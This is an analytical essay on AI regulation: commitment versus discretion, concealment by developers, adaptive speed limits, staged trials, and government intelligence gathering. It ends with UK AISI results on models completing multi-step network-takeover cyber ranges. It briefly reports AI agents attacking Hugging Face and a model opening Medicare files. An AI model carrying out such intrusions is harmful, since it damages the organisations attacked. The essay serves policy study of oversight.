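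Proponents of discretion want to avoid fixed statutory thresholds like the one in California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. The bill would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base model had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. Changing the threshold would have required a new bill, whereas an agency with the power to define which models were covered could have updated it much faster. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, similarly argues that law should create the infrastructure for making and applying rules, such as registers of frontier models and autonomous agents, as well as setting the rules themselves.

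Another way to avoid outdated definitions is to regulate companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that statutes cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Winter and Bullock note that the European Union's AI Act, which regulates models, leaves it unclear when a modified model counts as a new one.

Radical optionality allows fixed responses. Winter and Bullock list if-then commitments among the flexible rules they favour. They therefore disagree with Karnofsky mostly about timing and about how much anyone can usefully specify today.

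The proposal gives less guidance on when a government should use its new capacity. A reader commenting on Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, made this point and called it the harder problem. Treating regulation as an option to exercise later also has a difficulty. Waiting is valuable if better information arrives in the meantime, but much of that information comes from developers, who may keep it from reaching the government if they expect a harsh response.

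### Specific rules and broad principles

Deciding case by case still requires a standard. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines how specific that standard should be. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. For AI, a rule might require developers to follow a set protocol to test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release. A principle might require only that such models be safe and secure, leaving developers to work out how.

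Rules make it clear what companies must do, and they cost less to enforce. But they go out of date and encourage companies to meet the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose, as Volkswagen did when it cheated on diesel emissions tests. Principles last longer and let companies invent better safety measures, but they are harder to enforce and give officials more room for bias.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts watch closely how developers apply them, and quickly building up the regulator's expertise. Requirements should probably become more specific as good practices emerge. Some requirements can be more specific than others. For example, a government could set exact rules for protecting model weights but use a principle for a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure.

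Their advice assumes that the risks are changing quickly and are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but lack the right incentives, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. It also assumes that regulators, despite their limited expertise, are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. They accept that more rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong. The assumption about legal uncertainty looks doubtful, because even a developer rich enough to live with vague rules may wait to invest in safety until the rules become clearer, as the firm does in the model by Choi and colleagues.

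US nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. It began with detailed requirements, but these were burdensome and did not prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island, so the regulator relied more on principles from the 1990s. Schuett and colleagues caution that the comparison is imperfect. The US military developed nuclear technology first, so regulators initially knew more than the industry, whereas AI companies know more than regulators.

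The choice between rules and principles is separate from the choice between commitment and discretion. A government could commit to a heavy penalty for breaking a vague principle, or keep discretion over whether to enforce an exact rule. But relying on broad principles always gives officials some discretion, because someone has to judge whether a developer has met them.

### When hiding a danger is cheap

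In the running example, when concealment costs 9, a fixed response to every alarm leads the owners of dangerous systems to make them safe. Suppose instead that concealment costs only 6 and the government still promises to restrict every system that raises an alarm.

| What the owner of a dangerous system does | Cost of doing it | Chance of an alarm | Expected loss from restriction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
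| Nothing | 0 | 80% | 16 | 16 |
| Concealment | 6 | 30% | 6 | 12 |
| Precaution | 10 | 20% | 4 | 14 |

The owner now conceals. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are dangerous, and 70 of those escape detection, each causing society a loss of 50. The government also restricts 180 safe systems by mistake, each causing a loss of 10. The average loss under the strict rule is 5.3 per system, compared with 5.0 if the government ignored every alarm, so the strict rule is worse than having no policy.

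If every owner of a dangerous system conceals, only 30 of the 210 alarms are genuine. An official with discretion would notice this and stop responding, because one in seven is below the one in six at which acting is worthwhile. But if nobody responds, owners have no reason to conceal. The share of genuine alarms then rises to 31%, and the official wants to act on all of them.

As with precaution in the previous section, the two sides settle at an equilibrium. At a response rate of *r*, the owner expects to lose 16*r* by doing nothing and 6 + 6*r* by concealing. These are equal when *r* is 60%. (Precaution would cost 12.4 at that rate, compared with 9.6 for either alternative.) If *c* is the share of these owners who conceal, a dangerous system raises an alarm with probability 0.8 − 0.5*c*. The official is again indifferent only when one alarm in six is genuine:

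0.1(0.8 − 0.5*c*) / [0.1(0.8 − 0.5*c*) + 0.18] = 1/6

This gives *c* = 0.88, so 88% of the owners of dangerous systems conceal. The government acts on 60% of alarms, and society loses 5.0 per system, the same as it would without the test. Discretion avoids the extra harm done by the strict rule, but the warning signal no longer has any value.

### A promise to hold back

The government can do much better with a binding promise to act on only 60% of alarms. At that rate, a developer is equally well off concealing or doing nothing. If we assume that it then hides nothing, the test works as designed, and the government gets 60% of the 2.2 reduction in loss that a full response would achieve with a passive developer. The loss is therefore 5.0 − 0.6 × 2.2, or 3.68.

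| Policy when concealment costs 6 | Owners of dangerous systems who conceal | Society's loss | Loss if spending on concealment counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never respond | 0% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Fixed response to every alarm | 100% | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Discretion | 88% | 5.0 | 5.53 |
| Fixed response to 60% of alarms | 0% | 3.68 | 3.68 |

The promise stops the government from responding more often once developers become candid. It does not make the government more lenient on average, because the government also acts on 60% of alarms under discretion. Without the promise, an official facing candid developers would want to act on every alarm, so developers would hide information. Commitment is still useful when hiding is easy, but the government needs to commit to acting on fewer alarms than it will want to once developers are candid.

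Such a promise would be hard to defend in public, especially after an accident. For every 1,000 systems, the government would receive 260 alarms and ignore 104 of them, knowing that about 32 of those were genuine. The response rate can also be read as the severity of a restriction imposed after every alarm. A milder restriction, such as limiting a suspect system to a small group of customers, would be easier to justify than ignoring alarms at random. However, the arithmetic carries over only if a restriction that is 60% as severe also prevents 60% of the harm, which may not hold for a danger such as a stolen model.

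Responding too little is also safer than responding too much. A government that acted on 50% of alarms would lose 3.9 per system, while one that acted on 70% would lead developers to hide dangers again and lose about 5.2. Nobody knows how much developers really lose by hiding a danger. If it were 5 instead of 6, the highest response rate that keeps them candid would fall to 50%, so even 60% would be too high.

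Wills argues that companies will cooperate with supervisors because openness can earn them lighter oversight. That works only if the supervisor stays lenient after an open company reports something alarming. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* offers a reason to expect this leniency: supervisors and companies deal with each other repeatedly. A supervisor who punishes candour will get less of it next time, and a company caught withholding information can expect deeper and more expensive investigations. The argument is weaker for a scandal so large that politicians take the decision away from the supervisor.

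The example also leaves out half of what Wills proposes. Its official sees only an alarm, while a supervisor can ask for the logs, talk to staff or run an unexpected test. The essay on continuous supervision emphasizes this power because companies can more easily game reports and tests that they can predict. In the example, a fixed response to every alarm leads to precaution rather than concealment once hiding costs more than 8, so supervisors who raised the cost above that level would make a strict rule workable again. Their power to gather information may therefore matter more than their discretion, and a government could give them that power without giving them much discretion.

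### Capture and unequal treatment

Officials who are free to hold back may do so for bad reasons. One is *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator serves the interests of the companies it oversees instead of the public's. Capture can come from money, as when supervisors hope for a well-paid job at a company they supervise, or from culture, because people who spend years among impressive colleagues in an industry tend to adopt its outlook. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that most weaknesses of supervision, such as companies keeping secrets, affect other kinds of regulation at least as badly, but accepts that supervision tends to make capture worse. Supervisors have wide discretion and much of their work is confidential, so outsiders have little chance to notice when they become too lenient.

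The essay quotes a long list of remedies from Wills. Agencies could rotate supervisors between companies at least every five years, make them wait several years before joining a company they have supervised, and have other organisations review their work. They could also hire people with different views, appoint a devil's advocate, or divide supervision among overlapping agencies so that a company would have to capture several. But rotation removes supervisors just as they come to know a company well, and building that knowledge was the reason for giving each company its own team. A long wait before taking an industry job could also put off the specialists whom governments already struggle to hire.

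Regulatory capture is especially hard to detect when restraint is the right policy. Outsiders cannot easily tell a government that ignores four alarms in ten to keep developers candid from one that ignores them to please the industry. Publishing the intended response in advance would help, because outsiders could then compare what supervisors did with what they had promised, but it would again mean giving up some discretion.

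A related worry is that regulators may treat two developers with similar test results differently. Supporters reply that some differences are justified. A company with a good record may deserve more trust, and, as Schuett and colleagues note, principles let regulators take that record into account. Wills's list also includes *horizontal examinations*, in which supervisors look at the same issue across several companies at once. Bank supervisors used these more after the 2008 financial crisis, mainly to find risks that spread between banks, but the examinations would also make favouritism easier to notice.

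Those safeguards protect less well against a government that wants to treat a company unfairly. Winter and Bullock cite a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They admit that one might want the government to have the same powers in a real emergency. Partly for this reason, they leave wider emergency powers out of their proposal and rely on elected bodies to oversee the agencies. That oversight would help little if elected leaders were the ones abusing the new authorities, and Bullock concedes that he can't promise nobody will abuse them.

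Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes a case of discretion with little institutional support. Informal negotiations ended two restrictions, and neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thinks this improvised approach is working. Lawfare instead proposes a private industry body, like the one US securities brokers already have, that would write and enforce binding rules. All the relevant companies would have to join and fund it, and a government agency could direct or overrule it. Such a body could hire experts more easily than a government can, but it would start out closer to the industry than Wills's supervisors would.

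### How the regulator's uncertainty changes the answer

*Green antitrust conundrum* (Hashimzade, Hatsor and Jelnov, 2024) uses a model from competition policy to show that the choice between commitment and discretion can also depend on how unsure the regulator is. Some governments let competing firms cooperate on prices if this helps them pay for cleaner technology. The firms know what the technology costs, but the regulator does not. Even if it is cheap, they can therefore charge the high price they would need if it were expensive, and claim that the technology requires it.

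When an inspector sees a high price, it can investigate at a cost *d*, which always reveals the truth. Firms that have cheated pay a fine *g*, larger than *d*. Let ρ be the regulator's estimate of the chance that the technology is expensive. Under discretion, the inspector investigates only if the expected fine exceeds the cost. If it instead commits to investigating every high price, it prevents all cheating but pays for investigations that find nothing.

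| Regulator's belief | What happens under discretion | When commitment is better |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is very likely expensive | Firms may cooperate, nobody investigates, and firms cheat whenever they can | If investigation is cheap enough |
| Uncertain | Firms may cooperate, and cheat some of the time | If investigation is expensive enough |
| Technology is very likely cheap | The regulator forbids cooperation | If investigation is cheap enough |

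The middle row is surprising. Under discretion, the inspector has to be indifferent about investigating, which happens when firms with cheap technology cheat with probability

η = ρ*d* / [(1 − ρ)(*g* − *d*)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ρ is one half and the fine is 10. If an investigation costs 2, these firms cheat 25% of the time. If it costs 4, they cheat 67% of the time, because the threat to investigate is less believable. A higher investigation cost, *d*, also makes commitment more expensive, but in this middle range the benefit of ending the cheating grows faster. The bottom row compares commitment with a ban. A regulator that would otherwise forbid cooperation may be able to allow it safely by promising to investigate.

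Hashimzade and colleagues suggest that the model also applies to other policies in which a government grants favourable treatment on conditions it cannot observe. They mention British tax relief for research, where the tax authority found that about a quarter of small firms' claims for 2020/21 were wrong or fraudulent. Permission to release an AI system on condition that it is safe has a similar structure. The model suggests that if a regulator has little idea whether a developer is honest, it should be wary of relying on expensive investigations that the regulator can choose to skip.

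The comparison has limits, because firms in the model cannot hide the high price that prompts an investigation, and the investigation always reveals the truth. But an AI developer can sometimes suppress the alarm, and officials may remain unsure even after inspecting a system thoroughly. The model therefore gives clearer support for committing to investigate alarms than for committing to restrict whatever raises them.

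## The case for limits that move with the evidence

The policies discussed so far mostly involve a single decision about whether to allow a system or restrict it. A government can also let a system grow in steps and set the size of each step by what it knows at the time. Drug regulators do this by having a company test a new medicine on a small group, then on larger ones, and stop if the results look bad. The government fixes in advance the method for deciding from the evidence how far the company may go. Recent work in economics suggests that such limits can perform well even when the company knows more than the regulator, and that officials would have little reason to abandon them later.

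### A cap that follows the regulator's information

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes two ways of learning about a new technology. People learn *by doing* when they scale it up and observe the results, and *by waiting* when they learn more over time while its scale stays the same. In the model, scaling up is risky because it can't be reversed, while waiting delays the benefits. Some side effects appear only once enough people have used the technology for long enough.

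In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful. At each date *t*, a firm chooses a scale ℓ_t, which it can never later reduce. Society's payoff rises with scale if the technology is beneficial and falls if it is harmful. The firm's payoff is an increasing, convex function *g* of society's payoff, so the firm is more willing to gamble than society. This can be because others bear part of the harm or because the firm captures an outsized share of the gains. The firm always knows at least as much as the regulator, who doesn't know how much more the firm knows or how strongly it is inclined to gamble.

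An *adaptive speed limit* is a cap on scale at each date that moves with the regulator's own information. To find it, the regulator asks what it would do if it ran the technology itself, knowing only what it knows. It chooses the path that maximises

E[ Σ βᵗ⁻¹ V(μ, ℓ_t) ]

where V is society's expected payoff, μ is the probability that the technology is beneficial given the evidence so far, and β is the weight on the future. That path becomes the cap. The firm pays nothing while it stays at or below the cap and faces a prohibitive penalty if it goes above.

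The paper's first theorem is that this cap gives the best worst-case guarantee. Let φ be any policy the regulator might adopt, F what the firm might learn, U what it might want, and ℓ* the path it then chooses. The adaptive speed limit solves

sup_φ inf_(F,U) E[ Σ βᵗ⁻¹ V(μ, ℓ*_t) ]

The regulator assumes that each policy will be applied to the firm for which it works worst, and picks the policy with the best result under that assumption.

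To see why, suppose the firm happens to know exactly what the regulator knows. No policy can then do better than the regulator would by running the technology itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The cap guarantees at least as much. A firm that goes all the way up to the cap produces the result the regulator would have chosen. A firm that stays below it must have a private reason for caution, and since society is more cautious than the firm, society would agree if it had the same information. For a lower scale *a* and a higher scale *b*, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that

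V(*a*) − E[V(*b*)] ≥ (1/*g*′(0)) × (U(*a*) − E[U(*b*)])

If the firm prefers the lower scale, the right-hand side is at least zero, and so is society's gain on the left.

### A two-period example

The running example, with the same odds and stakes, can illustrate the cap. Suppose the first fifth of a product's life is a trial period. If everyone uses the product throughout its life, a dangerous system still causes society harm of 50 and a safe one still brings benefits of 10. Harm and benefit are proportional to the number of customers and how long they use the system. Nobody can take the system back from customers who already have it.

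The alarm has its usual error rates, but it needs both time and use, so officials learn whether it has gone off only in the second period, once a tenth of customers have the system. Releasing the system to more people during the trial doesn't let officials find out sooner.

| Policy | Loss from harm | Loss from forgone benefits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| A tenth of customers, permanently | 0.5 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
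| A tenth first, then everyone whatever the evidence | 4.1 | 1.62 | 5.72 |
| Nobody in the trial period, then a tenth, then everyone unless there is an alarm | 1.12 | 3.10 | 4.22 |
| A tenth first, then everyone unless there is an alarm | 1.22 | 2.92 | 4.14 |

The moving limit in the last row does best. Delay is worthwhile only if the government uses what it learns, which is why a limit of one tenth followed by automatic full release does worse than no limit.

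The developer's payoff has to change to fit the paper's assumptions. Suppose that, instead of losing 20 from any restriction, the developer shares fully in the benefits of a safe system and bears one-fifth of the harm from a dangerous one. It will want to expand in the second period whenever it puts the chance of danger below one half, although expansion is in society's interest only if that chance is below one in six.

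After an alarm, the government puts the chance of danger at 31% and limits the system to a tenth of customers. A developer whose private tests had lowered that figure to 25% would want to carry on, although society would be better off if it stopped. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this *weak optimism*. A developer whose tests had lowered the figure to 5% would also want to carry on, and society would benefit if it did. Both developers would give the government the same assurances, so the cap has to stop both to guarantee that it stops the first, even though this delays the better-informed one.

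Private knowledge still helps when developers learn that their systems are dangerous. Suppose every developer learns for certain, by the second period, whether its system is dangerous. Some dangerous systems will have raised no alarm, but their developers will now choose to stop at a tenth of customers. The average loss falls from 4.14 to 3.42, even though the government has learned nothing more.

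### Why officials would keep the limit

The second theorem in *Technology Speed Limits* applies when there is a finite number of possible scales. In that case, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that gives the best worst-case guarantee and is also *time-consistent*, so that the regulator never has reason to replace it partway through. Formally, after any history *h*, no replacement φ′ for the rest of the policy φ satisfies

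E[ V under φ′ | *h* ] ≥ E[ V under φ | *h* ]

for every possible combination of F and U, with a strict gain for at least one. V here stands for society's total payoff from that point on.

Koh and Sanguanmoo give three ways in which time consistency can fail:

- The firm may act strategically to change the rules. It could halt development, for example, in the hope that a worried government will offer easier terms. They compare this to the Coase conjecture, the idea that a monopolist selling a durable product cannot keep its price high, because customers who expect a later price cut will wait for it.
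- The regulator may learn what kind of firm it is dealing with. A policy that made sense as protection against one kind of firm looks pointless once the regulator has ruled that kind out.
- The regulator may lose its reason to follow through because the technology has already reached a larger scale.

The cap avoids these problems because each limit is what the regulator would choose anyway on its current evidence. If a firm stops early, the regulator infers that the firm has seen bad news and that society would also want to stop. The regulator then has no reason to offer easier terms to keep the firm going, so the firm gains nothing by stopping as a bluff. If the firm keeps growing, the regulator learns little more than that the firm has not found proof of danger. If the firm reaches the cap and asks for more room, it may be only weakly optimistic, so the regulator has reason to keep the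 cap where it is.

Other policies can match the guarantee without being time-consistent. Suppose a government took a deposit from each developer and returned it only once the developer had grown to its permitted scale. No developer would exceed the limit, and none would stop short of it without good reason. But partway through, officials would want to return the deposits early, so that developers with bad news could stop at once without losing their money.

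Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that this definition of time consistency is weak. It rules out only replacements that are at least as good against every possible firm, so an official who feels sure that a particular company is honest may still want to raise its cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the weakness an advantage, because the result then doesn't depend on what officials are trying to maximise. They add that the cap also passes a stricter test in which the regulator guards against the worst case at every stage.

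A more serious limitation is that the firm in the model can discover a danger but cannot remove it. In an extension, a harmful technology can become beneficial as safety research and new laws catch up, but the speed depends on scale and time, not on the firm's own effort. If developers could make their systems safe, a limit set by current evidence would have the same weakness as discretion, because officials would lift it once they believed everyone had taken precautions. Governments can keep a moving limit easily partly because it is less demanding than a threat meant to change behaviour.

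### From a fixed quota to a moving limit

The first version of Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), mainly considered a regulator that learns nothing while the firm learns as it develops the technology. In that case, the best guarantee came from a fixed fee for taking part and a hard quota on development. A firm that had paid the fee faced no further charge until it reached the quota. Near its end, the paper also allowed the regulator to learn, which turned the fixed quota into one that loosened or tightened with the regulator's beliefs.

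The November 2025 version made the moving quota central, under the name *adaptive sandbox*. It dropped the fee, because the model's government no longer counted tax revenue as a benefit, and added an analysis of time consistency. In the main model, learning still came only from scaling up. *Technology Speed Limits* added learning by waiting, which changed the quota into a limit on how fast a firm may scale up rather than how far.

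In the 2025 version, Koh and Sanguanmoo also explain why the limit should be hard. Without a hard limit, the regulator's worst case is a firm that grows just confident enough to continue unless it receives conclusive bad news. Rare, extreme disasters naturally produce this pattern, because each month without one makes the technology look safer. If potential harm outgrows potential benefit without bound as scale increases, society's worst-case loss without a hard limit is also unbounded. Koh and Sanguanmoo conclude that a firm's promise to learn from experience should not reassure anyone by itself, because a little learning can lead to worse results than none.

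Financial regulators have used similar limits for about a decade. In 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority proposed a *regulatory sandbox*, in which companies could try out new financial products for six months under lighter regulation before seeking wider approval. By 2020, more than 50 jurisdictions had similar sandboxes. Some limit the length of the trial, others the number of customers or the amount of money deposited, and almost all exclude certain products.

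Sandboxes have a mixed record. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite an estimate that the British scheme helped new financial technology firms raise 15% more capital, but this is weak evidence of whether it caught harmful products. They also cite a 2025 legal review by Allen, who found that regulators had come to promote the companies they admitted and had helped harmful products such as predatory loans to spread. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, official promotion works like a subsidy for growth and makes firms slower to stop when they receive bad news. A sandbox should therefore remove obstacles below the limit without rewarding companies for reaching it.

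### Why a tax does worse than a capped trial

Many economists would rather charge a developer for the harm it causes than limit its number of customers. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) shows why charging for harm is difficult when developers' beliefs are private.

Their model has two periods, one developer and *N* households. Let *b* be the net benefit of the system to each user and *d* the expected harm that each user's choice imposes on every household. The developer suffers only as much of that harm as one household does, so it releases the system if *b* is at least *d*. Society gains only if *b* is at least (*N* + 1)*d*, because the harm falls on all *N* households and the developer. Developers' estimates of *d* are also no higher than those of the rest of society.

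The government could tax the developer for damage after it occurs. This works perfectly if the developer and society have the same beliefs about the risk of harm. But an optimistic developer expects a small tax and releases too much, and one that is certain there will be no harm ignores the tax altogether. Limited liability makes the problem worse, because a company cannot pay for damage beyond its means.

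The government can instead charge in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. That tax has to correct for the developer's optimism by charging optimists more, so developers would pretend to be pessimists. A single tax rate for everyone can still produce the right final decision, because the government can set it at zero for a beneficial system and take all the revenue from a harmful one. But a single rate generally gets the size of the trial wrong, because it has to suit developers with different beliefs.

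Guerreiro and colleagues propose approval in two stages. The regulator first either approves the system for general release or sets a maximum number of users for a trial. After the trial, it approves the system or orders its withdrawal. In their model, this reaches the social optimum without the regulator needing to know what the developer believes, because every developer wants a trial at least as large as the socially optimal one and so chooses the maximum.

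The best trial size also has a formula. Let κ be the number of users needed to be sure of learning something. A smaller trial of *m* users succeeds with probability (*m*/κ)^α, where α is between zero and one. Let Λ be the expected future benefit of the information, divided by the immediate cost of giving one more person a risky system. If the best trial is smaller than κ, its size is

*m* = κ (αΛ*N*/κ)^(1/(1−α))

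A hypothetical example has a million people, κ = 100,000 and α = ½. If society's Λ is 0.1, the regulator should allow 25,000 users and has a 50% chance of learning something. A developer with a Λ of 0.16 would choose 64,000. The extra users would raise the chance of learning to 80%, but society considers the added risk too high.

The regulator does not have to commit in advance. It makes the second decision after seeing the results, choosing what then looks best, and the outcome is still optimal. As in the work by Koh and Sanguanmoo, this is partly because the developer can't invest in making the system safer.

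The two models differ on whether a government can undo a release. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a system withdrawn after the trial does no further harm. If the government in the two-period example could likewise take the system back from everyone after an alarm, it should let all customers use it from the start, and the average loss would be 3.24. A limit on the trial is worthwhile in that example only because release is irreversible. The distinction matters for AI because a company can switch off a service that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall model weights that strangers have downloaded.

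### Checking a finished system before release

A trial exposes some people to a system that may be dangerous. A regulator can try to learn the same things by testing the system after the developer has built it but before anyone outside uses it, when no hospital or bank depends on it yet. For simplicity, Guerreiro and colleagues count this kind of red-teaming as part of the trial, but the difference in timing can matter a good deal.

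The original version of the running example used a check of this kind. An alarm before release reduced the loss to 2.8, compared with 4.14 for the moving limit. Laboratory tests may be less informative than real use, but with the same rate of false alarms, a check before release would need to catch only 53% of dangerous systems to do as well as the trial that catches 80%. These comparisons somewhat overstate the check's value because they assume that testing takes no time.

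Examining finished systems also lets a government avoid dictating how developers build them. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Blattner, Nelson and Spiess in which a regulator can require a company to use only simple, fully transparent algorithms. That requirement is wasteful if complex algorithms perform much better and the company's aims are fairly close to the regulator's. Restricting the design is easier to justify when their aims differ widely.

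The two methods work best in sequence. A check before release can catch dangers that testers know how to look for, and a capped trial can then reveal harms that depend on the behavior of large numbers of people. Neither helps much if the system causes harm inside the company before either stage begins.

### What the limit has to measure

To cap scale, officials need a measure of it that they can observe. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest the computing power used in training as a possible measure for AI, and the number of users for financial products. Computing power is relatively easy to measure, but DeepSeek's cheap training run showed that it can be a poor guide to ability. Counting customers would have missed the Medicare breach, because the model responsible had none. For AI agents, a better measure might combine how many copies are running, for how long, and what they have permission to do.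 This would be harder to define in law and would require access to the developer's records.

The limit also has to be enforceable. The penalty for exceeding it is prohibitive in the models, but any penalty large enough to remove the temptation would work. A developer that expects to dominate a market by moving first may decide that an ordinary fine is worth paying. The power to stop a service or cut off its computing supply would be a stronger deterrent, provided officials discover the violation in time.

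A worst-case rule may also be a poor guide. Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves don't think robustness is often a good guide to policy, but they make an exception for risky technologies because weak optimism is a realistic danger and the losses can be enormous. Their rule is also less pessimistic than it sounds, because the regulator assumes the worst about the firm's knowledge and motives but uses its ordinary best estimate of whether the technology is dangerous.

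The best limit then depends on the estimate of how many systems are dangerous. In the two-period example, if one system in ten is dangerous, the best limit for the trial period is a tenth of customers. If fewer than about one in 13 are dangerous, the best policy is to have no limit during the trial. Experts' estimates of AI risk are far less precise than that. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey on the extreme risks of AI in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differed by a factor of about 100.

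The theorems therefore support a form of regulation but don't determine how strict it should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that where to set the limits, who should decide and how to enforce them are matters for democratic debate. In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following month. A limit that moved with the evidence would presumably have tightened after the attack, by an amount that depended on what officials already believed.

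### Concealment and rivals

Both models assume that the developer cannot tamper with the government's evidence, and of their assumptions this one fits AI worst. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, what the regulator learns depends only on the scale of the technology and the date. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the result of the trial is public. In the two-period example, a developer that put the chance of danger at 31% would want to expand, so it would prefer that no alarm sounded.

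Suppose concealment again reduces a dangerous system's chance of raising an alarm from 80% to 30%. If developers conceal and the government keeps the same moving limit, the average loss rises from 4.14 to 5.94. The limit then does worse than releasing everything at once, as the strict rule does when hiding is easy. A government that suspected concealment would have to give less weight to the absence of alarms, or obtain evidence that developers could not influence.

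Regulators can have private evidence too. The model by Koh and Sanguanmoo assumes that the developer knows everything the regulator knows, but a security agency might have learned of a planned attack that the developer hasn't heard of. In that case, the developer's choice to stay below its limit or push up to it reveals less than the model suggests.

Neither model deals with competition between developers in much depth. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat a race as a single firm that is more willing to take risks. This captures the pressure to move quickly, but their firm still never gains by expanding a system it knows to be dangerous. A developer that expects a rival to release something equally dangerous soon may see little point in holding back. It would always expand up to its limit, so the government could no longer rely on it to slow down when it privately learned of a danger. Guerreiro and colleagues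 model only one developer, though they cite work by Callander and Li (2024) in which more competition makes it harder for regulators to get reliable information from firms.

Rivals also complicate the limit. If ten developers each release a similar system to a tenth of the market, everyone may be using one before the trial is over. A government could cap their combined scale and use each trial's results to adjust everyone's limits. It would then have to decide how to divide the total, and a developer whose trial went badly would know that its results might also tighten its competitors' limits. Developers in other countries would not be covered unless their governments adopted similar caps, which is why Guerreiro and colleagues call international cooperation essential when harm crosses borders.

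## The case for investing in intelligence first

Fixed rules, official discretion and moving limits all depend on evidence, so a developer that tampers with the evidence weakens all three. Some researchers therefore want governments to start with *intelligence gathering*, which covers everything a government funds to learn about AI systems for itself, from testing laboratories to spying. They think the form of the response matters less, because officials will usually find a sensible way to handle a system if they know what it can do, and will choose badly under any procedure if they don't.

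*Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (Mulani and Whittlestone) describes a "foresight gap" in the British government, which could not see advances in AI coming and so made policy in a hurry after each surprise, such as the release of ChatGPT. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) argues that a government needs to know which models exist before it can enforce any rules about them.

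### Six ways to find out

| Means | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| State testing institute | What a model can do in the testers' set-up | Models the developer never hands over, and lapses in its procedures |
| Reporting duty | Plans, internal test results and incidents | Whatever the developer hasn't looked for or leaves out |
| Registry | Which models are in use and who is responsible for them | Unreleased models, and changes between updates |
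| Inspection | Logs, security, and whether staff follow the company's rules | Evidence buried in more data than inspectors can read |
| Whistleblower channel | Ignored warnings and doctored results | Dangers that no employee has noticed |
| Secret collection | Deliberate deceit, and the work of foreign developers | Context, and evidence that officials can use openly |

Mulani and Whittlestone propose that AI companies voluntarily send "training run reports" to a government team of one policy manager and two technical experts. Each report would list the tests the company had run, their results, the computing power it had used and the location of the hardware. Ideally, companies would send one report at least a month before training and another at least a month before release. The reports would be useful even if the government had access to the finished model, because companies run some tests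 that the government lacks the expertise to run, using a model does not reveal everything about it, and a report can arrive before the model exists.

Reporting can also backfire. A company that has to hand over alarming results may stop running the tests that produce them. Mulani and Whittlestone suggest that the government give assurances about how it will use the information, perhaps including protection from liability.

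The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would require less. Developers would register a model before public release, listing its size, training data, security and test results, and check the entry twice a year. A developer that failed to register would be fined a percentage of its turnover, and businesses would have to check that the models they use are registered. Developers would not need a licence. The proposal is cheap and fairly unobtrusive, but it would miss unreleased models such as the one that opened the Medicare files.

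Regulators in other industries check what companies report. McKernon and colleagues describe the US programme for dangerous germs and toxins, in which officials use inspections to confirm registrations and run background checks on key staff. Inspectors at an AI company would also need to know where to look, and an employee who reports a problem can tell them.

Secret collection is most useful when a developer is lying or is based abroad, but its findings can be hard to act on. An agency that learns of a danger from an intercepted message may be unable to cite the message in court without exposing its source. A domestic company that discovers its own government is spying on it will also probably become less frank.

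Few governments have much of this in place. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most had done better at creating institutions than at technical testing. Such a survey would not capture secret intelligence collection.

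### What British testers found in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested some models before release since around the start of 2024. Its cyber tests include *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a set of 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as cryptography and finding flaws in websites. A real attack combines many of these skills, so AISI also built *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One range, called "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over completely. The Decoder reports that AISI estimates human experts would need about 20 hours to finish it.

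In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called it a step up in a field that was already moving fast. A blog summary with the same title (2026) reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a multi-step test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

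OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts and passed 71.4% of expert tasks, according to Digital Watch. The same report lists Mythos Preview at 68.6% instead of 73%, so the two reports may have used different sets of tasks.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a range that no model had solved before in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can change its estimates of what the best systems can do. An approval based on the April test would therefore have been out of date before Anthropic released a model under a new name. The results are also uncertain because the samples are small. If the attempts are independent, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%.

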